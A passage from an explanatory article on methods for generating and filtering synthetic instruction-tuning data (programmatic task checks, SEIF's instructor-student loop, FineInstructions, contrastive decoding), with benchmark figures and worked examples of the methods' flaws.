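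The fitness of a task is the product of three values, each 0 or 1, so a single zero removes the task. The first value is 1 if the program runs without errors, the second if a language model finds the intended skill in it, and the third if the student solves the task in some but not all of its ten attempts. This product is stricter than the sum of scores in IDEA-MCTS, where high complexity could make up for low quality.

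About 36 percent of the candidates failed the check. Ordinary Evol-Instruct needed 5,463 candidates to produce 2,000 valid tasks, a loss of 63 percent. The check also removes sound tasks that are too easy or too hard, so neither figure is the rate of faulty tasks.

Running a program shows what it outputs, but not whether the program matches its description. One of the paper's examples combines three skills to find the smallest number of updates after which a polygon reaches a target area. It uses binary search, which works only if further updates never reduce the area, and the code doesn't ensure this. Suppose the first of three updates raises the middle point of a triangle by 2, which gives an area of 2, the second lowers the point again, and the third changes nothing. The right answer for a target area of 2 is one update, but the program checks two updates, then three, and reports that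 no solution exists.

A mismatch between a problem's description and its code matters when the student must write a program from the description, because a correct solution would fail the test. It does no harm if the student only has to predict the program's output, because the program defines the right answer. Human reviewers found the same mismatch in the logic puzzles described earlier.

With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 61.6 percent across five benchmarks after this training, compared with 55.1 before it and 54.2 after training on Evol-Instruct data. The paper takes the drop to 54.2 as evidence that Evol-Instruct narrows a model's range of solutions. However, this general claim depends almost entirely on one odd result, on the MBPP+ benchmark. There, the Evol-Instruct model scored 53.7 with one attempt and only 54.8 with eight, while the original model went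 from 51.3 to 68.3. On the other four benchmarks, the Evol-Instruct model averages 54.1 with eight attempts and the original model 51.8.

Although every training task was a program, the student also improved in mathematics. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition of 30 difficult problems, rose from 34.0 to 42.2 with one attempt per problem. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, its science score rose by 3.3 points, but its law and history scores fell slightly. On MMLU-Pro, another broad test, law and history scores improved, but by less than with Evol-Instruct data. A method that depends on running programs seems to help most in subjects where reasoning resembles calculation.

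### When a model has to do the checking

*SEIF* applies a similar loop to open-ended requests that a program cannot fully check, such as writing a review or a conversation. The rewriting model, or instructor, and the student start as copies of the same model and are trained in turn. Frozen copies of the latest student filter out contradictory instructions and judge the responses. If a response meets three of an instruction's five constraints, the student receives a reward of 0.6 and the instructor receives 0.4.

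To test the filter, human annotators introduced contradictions into half of a set of 400 instructions. It classified about 80 percent correctly, in all three rounds of training. Suppose that it is right 80 percent of the time on both sound and contradictory instructions, and that 10 percent of new instructions contain a contradiction. The contradictory share of what passes is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 0.027$$

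The filter would cut the share of contradictory instructions from 10 percent to under 3, but it would also remove a fifth of the sound ones. Training the instructor could raise the share again, because contradictory instructions that pass the filter tend to earn high rewards.

The results without the filter are some of the best evidence that training on faulty instructions harms a model. The student model is Qwen2.5 7B, and all three benchmarks test how well a model follows constraints.

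| Version | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 | 47.0 | 55.1 |
| Full method | 78.6 | 51.0 | 59.0 |
| Instructor not trained | 75.9 | 48.0 | 56.1 |
| No filter | 75.4 | 45.0 | 54.9 |

Without the filter, the student lost most of its gain on IFEval and ended below its starting point on the other two tests. Removing the filter may do more damage here than in ordinary rewriting, because the method itself can introduce some of the faults that the filter has to remove. The instructor can choose from 25 types of constraint, and one of them is "contradictory constraints", with a 1,000-word quotation of five characters as the example.

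The filter's prompt also allows it to reject an instruction only if it can name requirements that contradict each other, so an instruction that lacks information can pass. In one published example, the task is to turn a few facts about a restaurant into a sentence: its name, its Indian food, its low customer rating and a nearby café. By the third round, the instruction also calls for specific adjectives about the ambience and service, and a clause on the type of Indian cuisine. The data includes none of these details, so the student can earn a full reward only by making them up.

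Programs score IFEval, so a biased judge cannot explain the improvement on that test. Human raters also preferred the trained model's responses in 63 percent of comparisons and the original model's in 20 percent. But the gains level off quickly. A fourth and fifth round of training changed the IFEval scores of three student models by no more than 0.3 points each.

### Grounding instructions in documents

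A human-written document can supply the information that a rewriting model might otherwise omit or invent. Xu, Samia and Liu use documents only to find more keywords, and report that this improved their students considerably. In *FineInstructions*, documents supply most of the answer as well:

1. A small model turns real questions from chat logs, forums and search engines into about 18 million templates. "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" might become a question about removing some stain from some material.
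2. A search compares the meaning of each document with descriptions of the documents that would suit each template, and selects six templates per document.
3. Another small model fills in the blanks from the document and answers the question. At least 80 percent of the answer must be text copied from the document. If the document does not fit the template, the model can return nothing.
4. A judge model with 3.8 billion parameters rates each pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs with a 4 or 5 remain.

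To save computation in the third step, the model writes just the first and last words of a passage, and a program copies the rest.

This method avoids some of the faults of repeated rewriting. Each instruction goes through the process once, so errors do not build up over rounds. Its difficulty comes from the original question, and the search chooses simple and complex templates in roughly the proportions found in real conversations. The answer is also based on a source document, which leaves less for the model to invent.

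However, grounding does not guarantee that the answer is true. The top rating requires an answer that addresses the question without vague, repetitive or unnecessary text, so an accurate copy of a false statement from a web page could earn it. A passage written for another purpose may also answer a slightly different question from the one in the template.

The researchers trained models from scratch on this data instead of raw text. On three benchmarks of response quality, these models outperformed models trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents or from other synthetic versions of them. The comparison with other synthetic data is more informative, since a model trained on raw web pages has had less practice at answering questions. But that comparison does not isolate the effect of sound instructions, because the method also discards page headers and other clutter,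 and its questions follow the form of real requests.

### Improving the responses instead

A developer can also leave the instructions alone and change how the response model answers them. Contrastive decoding, which Ichinose and colleagues used in the experiment described earlier, favours tokens that tuning has made more likely. In its usual form, the method picks the token $y$ with the largest value of

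$$\log p_{\text{tuned}}(y) - \log p_{\text{base}}(y)$$

among the tokens that the tuned model considers reasonably likely.

Suppose the tuned model gives one token a probability of 0.50 and another 0.30, while the base model gives them 0.40 and 0.05. Greedy decoding picks the first. The differences in log-probability are 0.22 and 1.79, so contrastive decoding picks the second, which tuning made six times as likely. Without the restriction to likely tokens, contrastive decoding would instead pick a token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand.

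Ichinose and colleagues used the same instructions in both data sets, so the student models' gain on WildBench must come from the responses. But contrastive decoding does not check whether an instruction is sound. For the restaurant order with two chicken prices, it would favour a response that pointed out the conflict only if tuning had made the response model more likely to produce one.
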